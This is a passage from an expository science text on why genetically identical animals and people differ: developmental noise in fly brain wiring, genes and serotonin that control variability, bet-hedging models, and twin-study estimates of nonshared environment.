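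The model does not specify the source of the random changes, which could be developmental noise in the narrow sense or luck in finding food. The process could also begin before birth. If small random changes accumulate in the embryo, newborns will already differ, and the same kind of process can continue afterward. Differences at birth and a gradual build-up would then be two stages of one process.

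### Early behavior and later reproduction

Individuality among clones can matter for evolution if their habits affect the number or size of their young. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* (Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2023) reports on 34 Amazon mollies raised separately for 280 days, which produced 152 broods with 2,522 young. Some fish consistently had larger young than others (repeatability 0.40), and some had larger broods (0.18). A trade-off between the size and number of young explained only a little of this. The differences persisted, with lower repeatabilities of 0.13 and 0.08, after the researchers accounted for the trade-off, the mother's size and the age at which she began to reproduce.

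The researchers had also recorded how active each fish was and how long it fed during its first four weeks. Neither behavior directly predicted when the fish began to reproduce or the size of its broods or young. However, fish that fed longer in those weeks grew larger. Larger fish had larger young, but they began to reproduce later and did not have more young per brood.

The absence of a direct link is weak evidence that none exists. Early feeding accounted for about 27% of the variation in final body size, and body size for about 13% of the variation in the size of the young. Treated as simple correlations, these are roughly 0.52 and 0.36, which together imply a correlation of about 0.19 between early feeding and the size of the young. A study of 34 fish would detect a correlation that small about one time in five. The fish also found their food in the same place every day and could approach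 it safely, so how much they swam had few consequences. In a pond, where an active fish may find more food but also meet more predators, the same differences in behavior could matter more.

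## From chance brain wiring to behavior in flies

None of the experiments on mollies or mice identified the chance event that made one animal behave differently from another. Such events are easier to look for in fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*). The central part of a fly's brain has only about 100,000 neurons (Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz, 2021, *Behavior Individuality*), and researchers can label or silence small groups of them. They can also recognize many of the same neurons from one fly to the next, so they can check whether those neurons have different connections in flies with the same genes and whether the differences affect behavior.

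To show that developmental noise in the brain causes a difference in behavior, researchers need four kinds of evidence:

- The behavior is stable. Otherwise, a difference between two flies may last only a day.
- A structure that varies from brain to brain predicts the behavior.
- Changing the structure or its activity changes the behavior. Without this evidence, some third factor might affect both.
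- Offspring don't inherit the difference. If they do, genes may explain it.

Even all four together don't rule out small differences in surroundings, such as a drier patch of food in one corner of the vial. A left-right difference in the structure within the same brain helps rule these out, because the two halves share their genes and surroundings, as the two wings do in studies of fluctuating asymmetry.

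### Left and right turns in a maze

A fly in a small Y-shaped maze has to turn left or right each time it reaches the center. Each arm has a rounded dead end where the fly can turn around, so it makes the same choice hundreds of times an hour. The lighting is diffuse and the arms are alike, so neither direction has an obvious advantage.

Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, tracked hundreds of flies at once as they explored. In every strain they examined, from populations recently derived from the wild to inbred isogenic lines, some flies strongly favored left turns and others right turns. The biases lasted for life, but when the researchers mated two left-biased flies, the offspring were not left-biased.

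Turning bias was unrelated to differences in leg length, the direction the gut twisted, or the way a fly folded its wings. This counts against the simpler explanation that flies veer to one side because of a lopsided body, such as one with a longer leg, rather than because of their brains.

Buchanan and colleagues then silenced a group of neurons in the central complex, a brain region involved in planning movement. The flies' biases became more extreme in both directions. This shows that the brain affects how strongly flies are biased, but it doesn't explain why one fly favors the left and another the right. To explain that, researchers would need to find a difference between the two sides of the brain that matches each fly's preference. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a candidate from later work. In certain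 neurons that carry signals out of the central complex, the left-right difference in the density of synapses (the contacts through which neurons pass signals) predicts a fly's turning bias.

### Comparing flies with coin-flipping

A fly that chose each turn at random would rarely make equal numbers of left and right turns, so some apparent bias is inevitable. To measure the real spread in turning bias precisely, de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 years of Y-maze tests from one laboratory in *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*. The 183,496 flies made 79.8 million choices, an average of about 435 each.

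If every choice were a fair coin flip, the share of right turns among *n* choices would have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

If each fly's 435 choices were coin flips, the standard deviation between flies would be 2.4 percentage points, and about 95% of flies would turn right between 45 and 55% of the time. The real flies differed far more. Their relative spread ranged from less than 0.2 to more than 0.4, depending on the genotype. Since the average was close to 50% right turns, this corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, or four to eight times what coin-flipping would give.

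In a strain with a standard deviation of 10 points, about one fly in 22 would turn the same way at least 70% of the time. With 435 fair coin flips, a result that lopsided would be more than eight standard deviations from even and would practically never happen. Coin-flipping would account for only about 6% of the variance in such a strain.

This calculation treats every fly as if it had made the average number of turns. Scores for flies that make few turns vary more by chance, but not enough to explain the results. If half the flies had made 50 turns and the other half 820, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 5 points. Random error would also make the least active flies look the most biased, whereas de Bivort and colleagues found that flies that made more turns were very slightly more biased (r = 0.036). But chance may explain the extreme scores of the few flies that turned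 almost exclusively one way, because most of them had made fewer than 50 turns.

Streaks could also widen the spread. A fly with no lasting preference might make long runs of left and right turns and happen to finish with many more of one than the other. But to produce a standard deviation of 10 points, flies would have to repeat their previous turn about 95% of the time. Biases caused by streaks would also not persist for life, whereas those in the 2015 experiment did.

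De Bivort and colleagues tested enough flies to detect that the average fly turned right 49.6% of the time, rather than half. They considered whether the experimenters, who were all right-handed, had caused this bias, but could think of no convincing way that they might have. The average also varied a little with genotype. Of 569 genotypes, 47 had a statistically significant effect on it, when chance alone would produce about 28. Genes may therefore influence the average direction slightly, as well as how widely flies vary around it. But a shift of a few points in the average can't explain why flies of one strain differ by 40 points.

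### A visual circuit that forms partly by chance

The most complete case for developmental noise concerns a different behavior, how straight a fly walks toward an object. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, tested flies on a platform with a black stripe on either side. Water around the platform keeps the fly from reaching the stripes, so it walks back and forth between them. Biologists call this setup Buridan's paradigm, after the medieval puzzle of choosing between two identical options. Some flies stay close to the straight line between the stripes, while others wander widely. The researchers measured each fly's average distance from that line and called it stripe deviation.

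The researchers tested individual flies three times, on alternate days. The correlations between tests were 0.74 to 0.77, so about three quarters of the variation in a single test came from lasting differences between flies. Flies were equally consistent when tested repeatedly at four weeks old.

The researchers suspected that the differences came from the dorsal cluster neurons, a group of cells near the top of the fly's visual system. Each neuron sends its axon to the opposite side of the brain, where it ends in one of two regions. About three quarters of the axons end in the lobula, which combines information about vision and movement. The rest end in the medulla, which processes moving images, and reach the part that receives signals from directly in front of the fly.

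Chance helps determine where each axon ends, because neighboring cells inhibit one another as they develop and a slight early lead becomes permanent. This happens separately on each side of the brain, so one side of the medulla often receives more axons than the other. In 103 flies, the number of dorsal cluster neurons ranged from 22 to 68, and the number that reached the medulla from 6 to 23. The wiring in the medulla did not change in adult flies.

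Most flies had only a small left-right difference, and a few had a large one. The researchers measured each fly's behavior, then dissected its brain and traced these neurons. Flies with more uneven wiring in the medulla walked straighter (r = −0.67 between wiring asymmetry and stripe deviation). Asymmetry thus went with better performance, although biologists often treat it as a sign of poor development. Processing the two sides unequally may help a fly keep an object in front of it, because when the fly turns toward the object, the image moves from front to back across one eye and from back to front across the other.

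Linneweber and colleagues found this correlation by comparing 36 measures of behavior with 37 features of the neurons, or 1,332 pairs in all. With that many pairs and 103 flies, the strongest correlation produced by chance alone would probably be about 0.3 to 0.35. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.67, although picking the strongest result from a large set tends to exaggerate its size somewhat.

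#### Changing the circuit

The correlation alone can't show that the wiring affects how straight a fly walks, because flies that developed unevenly in general might also have walked differently for some other reason. To test this, the researchers used a toxin to stop the dorsal cluster neurons from signaling. The brains still differed in their wiring, but the correlation with behavior disappeared (r = −0.002). If general unevenness in the body had produced the correlation, silencing this one group of neurons should have left much of it intact.

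Silencing the dorsal cluster neurons also made flies wander farther from the straight line on average. These flies still responded to the stripes, so other parts of the visual system must contribute too.

The researchers also made the flies' visual input uneven. They tested 79 flies, chose the 20 that strayed most, covered one eye of each and tested them again. These flies walked straighter, but that alone would be weak evidence, because flies chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time. With a correlation of 0.75 between tests, they should move about a quarter of the way back to the average without any treatment. But covering one eye also improved the average performance of the whole group, which this effect can't explain.

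Covering an eye disrupts much more than one circuit, so making the dorsal cluster neurons themselves asymmetric was a more direct test. This also made flies orient better toward an object. Together with the silencing experiment, this is strong evidence that the circuit's asymmetry affects behavior.

#### Breeding from the straightest walkers

To test whether the differences were inherited, Linneweber and colleagues started with 47 males and 37 females from a genetically varied laboratory strain. They mated the three males and three females that walked straightest, and did the same with the three of each sex that strayed most. The two sets of offspring did not differ in stripe deviation or in six other measures. Each set varied about as widely as the parents' generation.

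The more extreme the parents were, the smaller the heritability this experiment could have detected. If stripe deviation follows a bell curve, the three most extreme flies of each sex would be about 1.8 standard deviations from the average, so the two groups of parents would differ by about 3.7 standard deviations. Multiplying this difference by the heritability gives the expected difference between their offspring. A heritability of 0.3 would therefore separate the offspring groups by about 1.1 standard deviations, which would be easy to detect. A heritability of 0.05 would separate them by only 0.18 standard deviations, and detecting that reliably would take nearly 500 offspring in each group. The experiment makes a large genetic contribution unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

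In two lines inbred for 20 generations, individual flies differed from each other at least as much as flies in the varied strain did, and these differences were also stable. However, the two lines had clearly different averages. Genes therefore affect how straight flies walk in general, but they don't seem to explain much of the difference between flies of the same strain.

### Choosing between two unpleasant smells

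Churgin and colleagues looked for the source of another individual difference, a fly's preference between two odors that flies usually avoid. Each isogenic fly walked in a narrow tunnel with one odor at each end, and the researchers recorded where it spent its time. They then held the fly's head still and measured neural activity in its brain as it smelled 12 odors.

Sensory neurons carry signals from the fly's antennae to about 50 small clusters of synapses, called *glomeruli*. There they connect to projection neurons, which carry the signals deeper into the brain. The researchers measured activity in both the sensory neurons and the projection neurons of five glomeruli.

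A formula based on projection neuron activity accounted for 15% of the variance in odor preference among the first 47 flies. The researchers then applied the same formula to 22 new flies, and it accounted for 31%. For all 69 flies together, the figure was 20%. The test on new flies matters because a formula fitted to a few dozen animals may reflect chance peculiarities of those animals. The activity pattern was mostly a contrast between two glomeruli, DM2 and DC2. Flies whose projection neurons responded more strongly in DM2 than in DC2 tended to prefer one odor, and flies with the opposite pattern tended to prefer the other.

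Sensory neuron activity accounted for only 3%, which suggests that the difference arises where these neurons connect to the projection neurons. But this comparison used only 35 flies, and the 95% interval extends to about 23%, so the sensory neurons could be nearly as informative as the projection neurons.

The brain activity seems to reflect a fly's preference, and not merely what the fly had recently smelled. Spending more time near one odor during the preference test could have changed how a fly's brain later responded to it. To test this, Churgin and colleagues gave other flies the same sequence of odors that earlier flies had experienced, without letting them choose. The formula that predicted preferences accounted for only 2% of the variation in these flies' experience with the odors.

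The researchers next measured the density of a protein that marks synapses in the sensory neurons' endings. This density accounted for about 9% of the variance in preference in 53 flies. In the 31 flies held back to test the formula, it accounted for 8%, which was not statistically significant.

They also built a computer model of the circuit, with 3,062 neurons and connections copied from a map of a real fly brain. They varied the model in several ways and compared the results with the activity of real flies. Changing the density of synapses onto the projection neurons, or the makeup of the sensory neuron population, produced differences concentrated in particular glomeruli, as in the real flies, but randomly changing only the timing of the incoming signals did not. The simulation shows that variation at these synapses could produce the observed pattern, but something else may be responsible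 in living flies.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the dorsal cluster neurons. Churgin and colleagues did not change the synapses to see whether preferences changed, and they describe the ultimate source of the variation as a mystery. It might be random molecular motion, or something as trivial as how full the food vials were. They also cite earlier work that found similar correlations for other behaviors. In males, for example, the number of connections between two types of neuron correlates with how much the fly sings during courtship.

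### How much of the behavior the brain measurements explain

The shares of variance below are squared correlations, and the 95% intervals follow from the correlations and the numbers of flies.

| Brain measurement | Behavior | Flies | Variance explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry of dorsal cluster neurons in the medulla | Walking straight toward a stripe | 103 | 45% | 30–59% |
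| Activity of projection neurons | Choice between two odors | 69 | 20% | 6–38% |
| Density of synapse protein | Choice between two odors | 53 | 9% | 0–28% |

The repeated tests suggest that about a quarter of the total variance in stripe deviation is temporary, so the unexplained part isn't all due to other differences in the brain. If another 45% is associated with the asymmetry of the dorsal cluster neurons, about 30% comes from lasting differences that the asymmetry does not explain.

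Odor preference is harder to measure, so its figures are less certain. Churgin and colleagues estimated that activity in the projection neurons would account for 46% of the variance in preference if both were measured without error. The 90% interval runs from 6% to 90%, so the circuit could explain most of the variance or very little.

Small genetic differences could also account for some of the remaining variation. After 20 generations of brother-sister mating, a little over 1% of the original heterozygosity remains, and more can survive wherever flies with two identical versions of a gene die or fail to breed. So little genetic variation is unlikely to explain the walking results, because inbred flies differed from one another as much as genetically varied ones did. Genetic differences are harder to rule out for the synapse measurements, because those flies came partly from a stock that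 the researchers had not bred into their isogenic line.

### Habits that depend on the arena

A fly that walks straight in one test may not do so in another. Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, measured the same flies in different settings. Individual differences in walking speed largely persisted when the researchers changed the temperature or turned off the lights (correlations of about 0.8), but the correlation fell to 0.09 between a round arena and a Y-maze. The correlation for avoiding the center of the arena fell from about 0.7 to 0.03, perhaps partly because every spot in a narrow maze is close to a wall, so the measure doesn't mean the same thing there.

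A more troubling result comes from comparing flies in two round arenas with the same pair of black stripes, one lit by fluorescent tubes and the other by LEDs. On average, flies behaved similarly in both. But how strongly an individual oriented toward the stripes in one arena did not predict how strongly it did so in the other, although measures of its general activity were consistent between the two.

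If the asymmetry of the dorsal cluster neurons correlated with orientation at 0.67 in both arenas, and nothing else linked a fly's scores in the two, those scores should correlate at about 0.45 (0.67 × 0.67). A correlation that strong should usually be detectable in the 54 flies that Mathejczyk and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough, because they measured orientation differently from the 2020 study and did not examine the flies' brains. Still, it suggests that the wiring may predict how straight a fly walks under particular conditions better than it predicts any general trait such as attentiveness.

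*Individual, but not population asymmetries, are modulated by social environment and genotype*, a study of five isogenic strains, found that individual flies preferred circling in one direction more strongly when they were with another fly than when alone.

Learning is another source of differences. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* (2026), Riddha Manna, Ana Marija Jakšić and colleagues studied flies from 90 isogenic populations. Hassan's commentary *How experience shapes individuality* (2026) describes how the flies chose between a blue and a green tunnel and received a mild electric shock in one of the colors. As the flies learned, the distribution of their behavior changed. A fly's first choice also affected how it learned, so a small initial bias could influence later behavior through experience. It is not yet clear how long these effects last.

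### Wiring that hardly varies

Much of the fly brain develops far more consistently than the dorsal cluster neurons do. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* reports that one group, the H-neurons, connects to a small structure on the right side of the brain in about 95% of flies and on both sides in the other 5%. A circuit can therefore be strongly asymmetric and still be nearly the same in every fly. *Sequential formation of Drosophila circuit asymmetry via prolonged structural plasticity* (Markovitsch, Mitić and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactions between growing neurons also help produce this asymmetry, so such interactions can make wiring consistent as well as variable.

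Large errors seem to be uncommon. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* reports only occasional neurons with an unusual shape among more than 6,000 imaged fly brains. In one brain, an axon that normally stays on its own side had crossed to the other but still reached the right target region there, so even a conspicuous detour need not connect a neuron to the wrong part of the brain.

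## Genetic control of how much identical animals vary

Genetically identical flies vary a lot in some neural circuits and hardly at all in others. Testing whether some genotypes also produce more variation than others requires measuring many individuals of each genotype.

A genotype can affect the average of a trait and, separately, the spread around that average. Suppose flies from two inbred lines turn right 50% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between flies is 10 percentage points in one line and 20 in the other. If the biases follow bell curves, about 5% of flies in the first line turn the same way at least 70% of the time, compared with 32% in the second. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

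### Lines with the same average and different spreads

Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability*, tested 159 lines descended from wild flies caught at a farmers' market in Raleigh, North Carolina. They put an average of 110 females from each line into Y-mazes for two hours. The lines did not differ significantly in their average turning direction (p = 0.85), but they did differ in how much individuals within a line varied (p < 0.00001).

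A fly's line is still a poor guide to how biased that fly will be, because even a highly variable line has many flies near the middle. Judging from the test statistics, line accounts for only about 6% of the variance in how far individual flies are from their line's average. If the biases follow bell curves, however, that 6% means the lines' standard deviations typically differ from their mean by about a fifth, and their variances by about two fifths.

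Farm animals show a similar combination. Hill and Mulder (2010), in *Genetic analysis of environmental variation*, collected estimates for traits such as body weight and litter size. The median heritability of residual variance was only 3%, but the genetic standard deviation was about 30% of the average residual variance. Breeding for uniformity is therefore possible but slow. In one experiment, breeders selected rabbits for high or low variation in birth weight within litters. The animals responded in the first generation, then not again until after the fifth.

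Ayroles and colleagues tested inheritance more directly by crossing lines. Crosses between two highly variable lines produced highly variable offspring, while crosses between two lines with little variation produced offspring that also varied little. A fly therefore inherits a tendency toward strong or weak biases, but earlier breeding experiments showed that it doesn't inherit its parents' preference for left or right.

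The crosses also help rule out damage from inbreeding as the cause of high variability. Inbred animals often carry two copies of a harmful gene variant, which might disrupt their development and make them more variable. Crossing two unrelated lines should hide most such variants, yet the offspring of the variable lines remained just as variable. Leftover genetic differences within lines don't explain the result either, because the amount of these differences in a line was unrelated to how much its animals varied (r² = 0.0005). Ayroles and colleagues did not cross a variable line with a uniform one, so the experiment doesn't show which tendency would prevail in the offspring.

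### A gene that limits the spread

The researchers then searched the lines' genomes for variants associated with spread. They found 36 with a p-value below 0.00001. Chance alone would produce about 19 results that strong among the roughly 1.9 million variants they tested, so many of the 36 are probably false positives.

Ayroles and colleagues tested one of the genes they had identified, *Ten-a*, in other flies. It was a plausible candidate because it helps synapses form and is necessary for the normal development of the central complex, where Buchanan and colleagues had found neurons that affect the strength of turning biases. Flies with two nonfunctional copies of *Ten-a* varied more in turning bias than flies with one (p = 0.0074), and deleting the stretch of chromosome that contains the gene had the same effect. The average direction did not change in either experiment.

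They also reduced the activity of *Ten-a* for three days at a time, starting on different days of development. The spread increased most when the reduction began on day 7, in the middle of the pupal stage, when *Ten-a* is normally most active and the central complex is forming. They triggered the reduction by warming the flies, and control flies that were only warmed did not become more variable. A brief change during development can thus alter how much adults differ without biasing them toward either direction.

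*Ten-a* does not seem to be part of a general system for precise development. The lines also differed in how much their flies varied in sleep, activity, starvation resistance and recovery from cold, but lines that varied a lot in turning bias did not generally vary a lot in these other traits. Other studies had measured some of these traits in only 32 to 50 flies per line, so a weak correlation could have gone unnoticed, but a strong one should have been visible. Its absence supports Houle's doubt that one animal's traits are all equally stable.

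### Serotonin in flies and worms

In 2012, Jamey Kain and colleagues reported that serotonin, a chemical that adjusts the activity of many neurons, affects how much flies differ in their attraction to light. They compared an ordinary laboratory strain with flies that have a mutation in *white*, a gene that helps cells import the raw material for serotonin. Mutants can have as little as a fifth of the normal amount of serotonin in their brains. Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021) report in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* that the ordinary flies varied about 1.5 times, and the mutants about 1.8 times, as much as they would if every fly had the same preference and scores differed only by chance.

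*White* mutants also see poorly, which could have affected their choices, but serotonin is a better explanation. *Mutants of the white ABCG Transporter in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that feeding the mutants a serotonin precursor restored normal behavior, while a drug that blocks serotonin production made ordinary flies behave like mutants.

The experiment doesn't separate the average from the spread as cleanly as the turning experiments do. The mutants chose the light 61% of the time and ordinary flies 76%, and percentages can vary less as they approach 100. Drugs can also shift the average directly. In *Contrasting Effects of Larval Escitalopram and Serotonin-Synthesis Inhibitor on Adult Phototaxis*, *white* mutants given the serotonin precursor chose the light less often.

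Serotonin doesn't reduce variation in every behavior. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling*, male flies raised with spiders varied more in turning bias than those raised without them (a median deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.08). A drug that blocks serotonin production reduced this variation in the flies raised with spiders, whereas the same drug had increased variation in light preference. De Bivort and colleagues also found that the effects of serotonin and *white* depended on which behavior they measured.

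Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, also distinguish between how much flies' turning biases differ at the start of adulthood and how much each fly's bias changes from day to day. They estimated both by testing flies from ten inbred lines repeatedly for three weeks. The lines differed in both, and one did not predict the other. Drugs that raised or lowered serotonin production hardly affected the initial differences but made each fly's bias less stable. Flies with a mutation in a gene for making serotonin showed no clear change in either quantity, so the drug results warrant some caution.

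Serotonin has nearly the opposite effect in the worm *C. elegans*. Stern, Kirst and Bargmann, in *Neuromodulatory Control of Long-Term Behavioral Patterns and Individuality across Development* (2017), tracked the foraging of single worms throughout development and found that some consistently roamed more or less than others. According to *Scientists shed light on biological roots of individuality* (2018), removing serotonin drastically reduced the number of worms with their own roaming patterns. Individuality among worms therefore depends on a working signaling system and isn't simply a failure of control. Harel, Ali Nasser and Stern, in *Mapping the developmental structure of stereotyped and individual-unique behavioral spaces* (2024), recorded about 2,200 worms and found that changes to several such signaling systems, and to the environment, altered individuality.

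Zebrafish larvae are a vertebrate example: individuals tend to circle either left or right when the lights go out. Hageter, Waalkes and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental and Molecular Modulation of Motor Individuality in Larval Zebrafish*, disrupted these preferences by blocking Notch, a pathway through which neighboring cells influence one another's fates. Raising the larvae in warmer water reduced the number that preferred left, but the presence of other larvae, saltier water and continual shaking had no significant effect.

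### Mice with weaker gene silencing

Cells keep many genes switched off by adding chemical marks to the DNA or packing it tightly. Whitelaw and colleagues tested whether weakening this silencing makes inbred mice more variable. The gene *Dnmt3a* encodes an enzyme that adds such marks. Mice with only one working copy of it varied more in weight at three weeks than their normal littermates. The difference was significant among mice that inherited the damaged copy from their father (p = 0.01).

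Reducing another silencing protein, Trim28, had a larger effect in adults. Between 20 and 40 weeks of age, 25 females with half the normal amount weighed 34.2 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Their 15 normal littermates weighed 28.9 grams, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The standard deviation was 22% of the mean in the first group and 15% in the second. Only some of the mice with the Trim28 mutation became obese.

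Dalgaard, Landgraf and colleagues (2016), in *Trim28 Haploinsufficiency Triggers Bi-stable Epigenetic Obesity*, interpret this as two distinct outcomes rather than a wider range around one. The data from Whitelaw and colleagues fit that interpretation quite well. If half the mutants were obese and each half varied as much as normal mice do, averages of about 28 and 40 grams would produce the observed spread, and the lean half would weigh about the same as normal littermates.

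Mice with less Trim28 also varied more in how much they explored an open arena. The mice that behaved unusually were not the heaviest, so obesity doesn't explain their behavior. Whitelaw and colleagues found no new genetic changes in the mutants, but their method compares amounts of DNA and would miss changes to single letters.

Reducing two other proteins involved in gene silencing, Dnmt1 and Baz1b, did not change the spread in body weight. It might still have affected traits that the researchers did not measure.

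### How varied offspring can help a genotype

Natural selection may favor precise development where it is possible. Hill and Mulder show that when the best value of a trait stays constant and the population is close to it, selection should reduce residual variance toward zero, unless mutations keep restoring it. But variation can be useful when conditions change unpredictably, because a genotype that produces varied offspring will have some that suit whatever conditions arrive. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*.

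In a hypothetical population, flies that seek the sun do well in cool years and flies that seek the shade do well in hot years. Cool and hot years are equally common, and flies cannot predict which is coming. The table gives the number of surviving offspring per fly for three genotypes.

| Offspring produced | Cool year | Hot year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sun-seeking | 4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
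| All shade-seeking | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Half of each | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.52 |

The all-sun-seeking genotype has the highest arithmetic mean, but populations grow by multiplication. One cool year and one hot year multiply its numbers by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The geometric mean is the square root of this, 0.89 per year, so the genotype is dying out. The mixed genotype grows by a factor of 2.1 × 1.1 = 2.31 over the same two years. If each genotype started with 100 flies, five cool and five hot years would leave about 33 flies of the first and 6,600 of the mixed one.

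The best mixture depends more on the weather than on the rewards. If the wrong preference were always fatal, a genotype with a share *f* of sun-seekers would grow by a factor of 4*f* × 2(1 − *f*) over the two years. This product is largest when *f* is exactly one half, even though sun-seekers have twice as many offspring in their good years. Maloney and colleagues prove a similar result for animals that can change during their lives, showing that the best share to switch in any period equals the probability that the environment will switch.

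A mixture is an advantage only in some conditions. If every year were cool, a genotype that produced only sun-seeking flies would easily win, and flies that could forecast the weather and choose accordingly would do better than any mixture. The risk must also affect many members of a genotype at once. If each fly faced an independent danger, good and bad luck would average out within every generation, and the genotype with the highest arithmetic mean fitness would win.

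This variation benefits the genotype, which leaves more descendants, so it doesn't require selection for the good of the species. Cori Bargmann, one of the researchers in the worm study, seemed to suggest otherwise when she said that "someone's got to be doing something different for a species to survive."

### Whether flies hedge their bets

To show that variation is bet-hedging, researchers would need to establish that different phenotypes do best in different conditions, that these conditions vary unpredictably, and that offspring don't simply inherit their parents' phenotype. Most importantly, they would have to follow variable and uniform genotypes through many generations of real fluctuations and find that the variable ones grow faster in the long run. The amount of variation a genotype produces must also be heritable for selection to act on it, and crosses between fly lines support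 this for turning bias.

In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied the descendants of one wild female from Cambridge, Massachusetts. The flies' preferred temperatures had a standard deviation of 1.4 °C, and their preferences for light or shade persisted from one day to the next (r = 0.71). Breeding from flies with extreme light preferences gave a heritability of −0.026, with a standard error of 0.048.

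That estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the parents came from a line that the researchers had already inbred for ten generations. Only about a tenth of the original heterozygosity would have remained, so heritability was likely to be low even if genes influence light preference in the wild, and Kain and colleagues cite evidence that they do. A more useful finding is that the inbreeding had not narrowed the spread of light preferences, so genetic differences among the original female's descendants probably contributed little to it.

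They then simulated flies in Boston's weather from April to October. Warmth made the simulated flies mature faster but die younger. In one version, each fly inherited its mother's temperature preference exactly, and in the other it received one at random. Random preferences produced about 2% more flies by the end of the season. With inherited preferences, the cool spring favored warmth-seekers, whose descendants then fared badly in summer.

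This advantage fell to about 0.2% when the researchers used real temperatures and cloud cover from 2007 to 2010. Random preferences did better than inherited ones in 68% of 3,000 simulated seasons, but inherited ones did better when the average temperature was 2 °C higher. Even a small advantage can matter over many seasons. However, the simulation shows only that bet-hedging could work in Boston, and doesn't establish that it is why the flies vary.

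Krams and colleagues tested a prediction from this work, that flies from less predictable climates should vary more. Finnish flies varied 1.65 times as much in light preference as chance alone would produce, and Kenyan flies 1.30 times. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with only two countries, any other difference between them could be responsible. The flies were also offspring of wild parents, not members of isogenic lines, so the Finnish population may have had more genetic variation in light preference.

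The main alternative is that variation has no benefit but would take too many resources to remove. For example, halving the relative spread in a cell's molecule count can take about four times as many molecules. Backup genes and error correction use resources too. Mutations may also keep disrupting whatever precision selection achieves, as damage to *Ten-a* and *Trim28* does in the laboratory. This explanation seems more natural for turning bias, because it is hard to see how weather would favor flies that turn left.

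The large differences between lines count against the simplest version of this view. The Raleigh lines came from one population, and turning varied much less in some lines than in others, so flies can evidently develop with less variation in this behavior. But Ayroles and colleagues did not measure whether the more uniform lines grew more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Bet-hedging remains a reasonable hypothesis for temperature and light preferences but is speculative for most other behavior.

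The evidence that genes control how much identical animals vary is much stronger than the evidence for why they do. The amount of developmental noise can differ even within a species. Changing one gene, or its activity for three days, can raise or lower the variation in a trait, sometimes without changing the average. Less serotonin makes flies differ more in light preference but makes worms differ less in roaming, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict. The variation measured in one genotype is therefore an unreliable guide to the variation in another, even when their averages are the same.

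## Identical twins and the nonshared environment

A pair of identical twins is an isogenic group of two, which is too small to measure how much people with that genotype vary. With several hundred pairs, researchers can estimate how much people with the same genes and the same home differ on average. Most of what they know about residual variation in human personality and values comes from such pairs.

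### What the twin correlation measures

Suppose a person's score on a questionnaire is the sum of two parts, F and U. F is whatever makes twins alike, including their genes and the effects of a shared upbringing. U is whatever makes them differ, and one twin's U is unrelated to the other's. The correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins is then

r_MZ = V_F / (V_F + V_U)

This has the same form as repeatability, with the two members of a pair in place of two measurements of one animal. The rest of the variance, 1 − r_MZ, comes from U, and psychologists call it the *nonshared environment*. The name is misleading because U includes much that isn't environmental in the ordinary sense. The definition in *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology*, for example, covers peer relationships, random biological noise during development and measurement error. Even an event that happens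 to both twins can contribute if it affects them differently, as when their parents' divorce upsets one more than the other.

Researchers need fraternal twins only to divide F into genes and shared environment. Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary among people, so in the simplest model the genetic share is twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.25, genes account for 0.40 of the variance, the shared environment for 0.05, and the nonshared environment for 0.55. This calculation assumes that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins do. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates for genes and the shared environment change, but the estimate for the nonshared environment stays at 0.55.

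Some of the 0.55 unshared variance is measurement error. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people. The other 0.20 is error, and all of it is unshared because the errors in the two twins' scores are independent. That leaves 0.35 for real differences between twins, which is 44% of the real variance (0.35/0.80). The twins' true scores correlate at 0.56 (0.45/0.80).

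If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, two strangers differ by 11.3 points on average and identical twins by 8.4. With a questionnaire that had no measurement error, the averages would be 10.1 and 6.7, so identical twins would differ about two thirds as much as strangers.

The correction depends on how researchers estimate reliability. Many check how consistently people answer similar questions on a single occasion. A twin in a bad mood that day may answer all the questions gloomily, and researchers using this method will count the mood as a real difference between the twins.

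### How alike identical twins are in personality

*Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024) discusses a 1976 book by John Loehlin and Robert Nichols, who had studied 850 sets of twins. Genes accounted for about 40% of the variance in personality. The environment seemed to account for at least half, yet growing up in the same home hardly made twins more alike. Consistent with these estimates, Eaves and colleagues cited identical-twin correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 for many personality traits and attitudes.

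Many of these differences last. Plomin cites research on adults in which unshared influences on personality correlated at about 0.50 over five years, and concludes that these influences contribute equally to change and continuity. But if the estimates include measurement error, as twin estimates usually do, the real differences are more stable than that. In the example above, even permanent differences would give a correlation of only 0.64 (0.35/0.55), because the errors are new each time. A correlation of 0.50 would mean that almost four fifths of the real difference persisted.

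### Values and political attitudes

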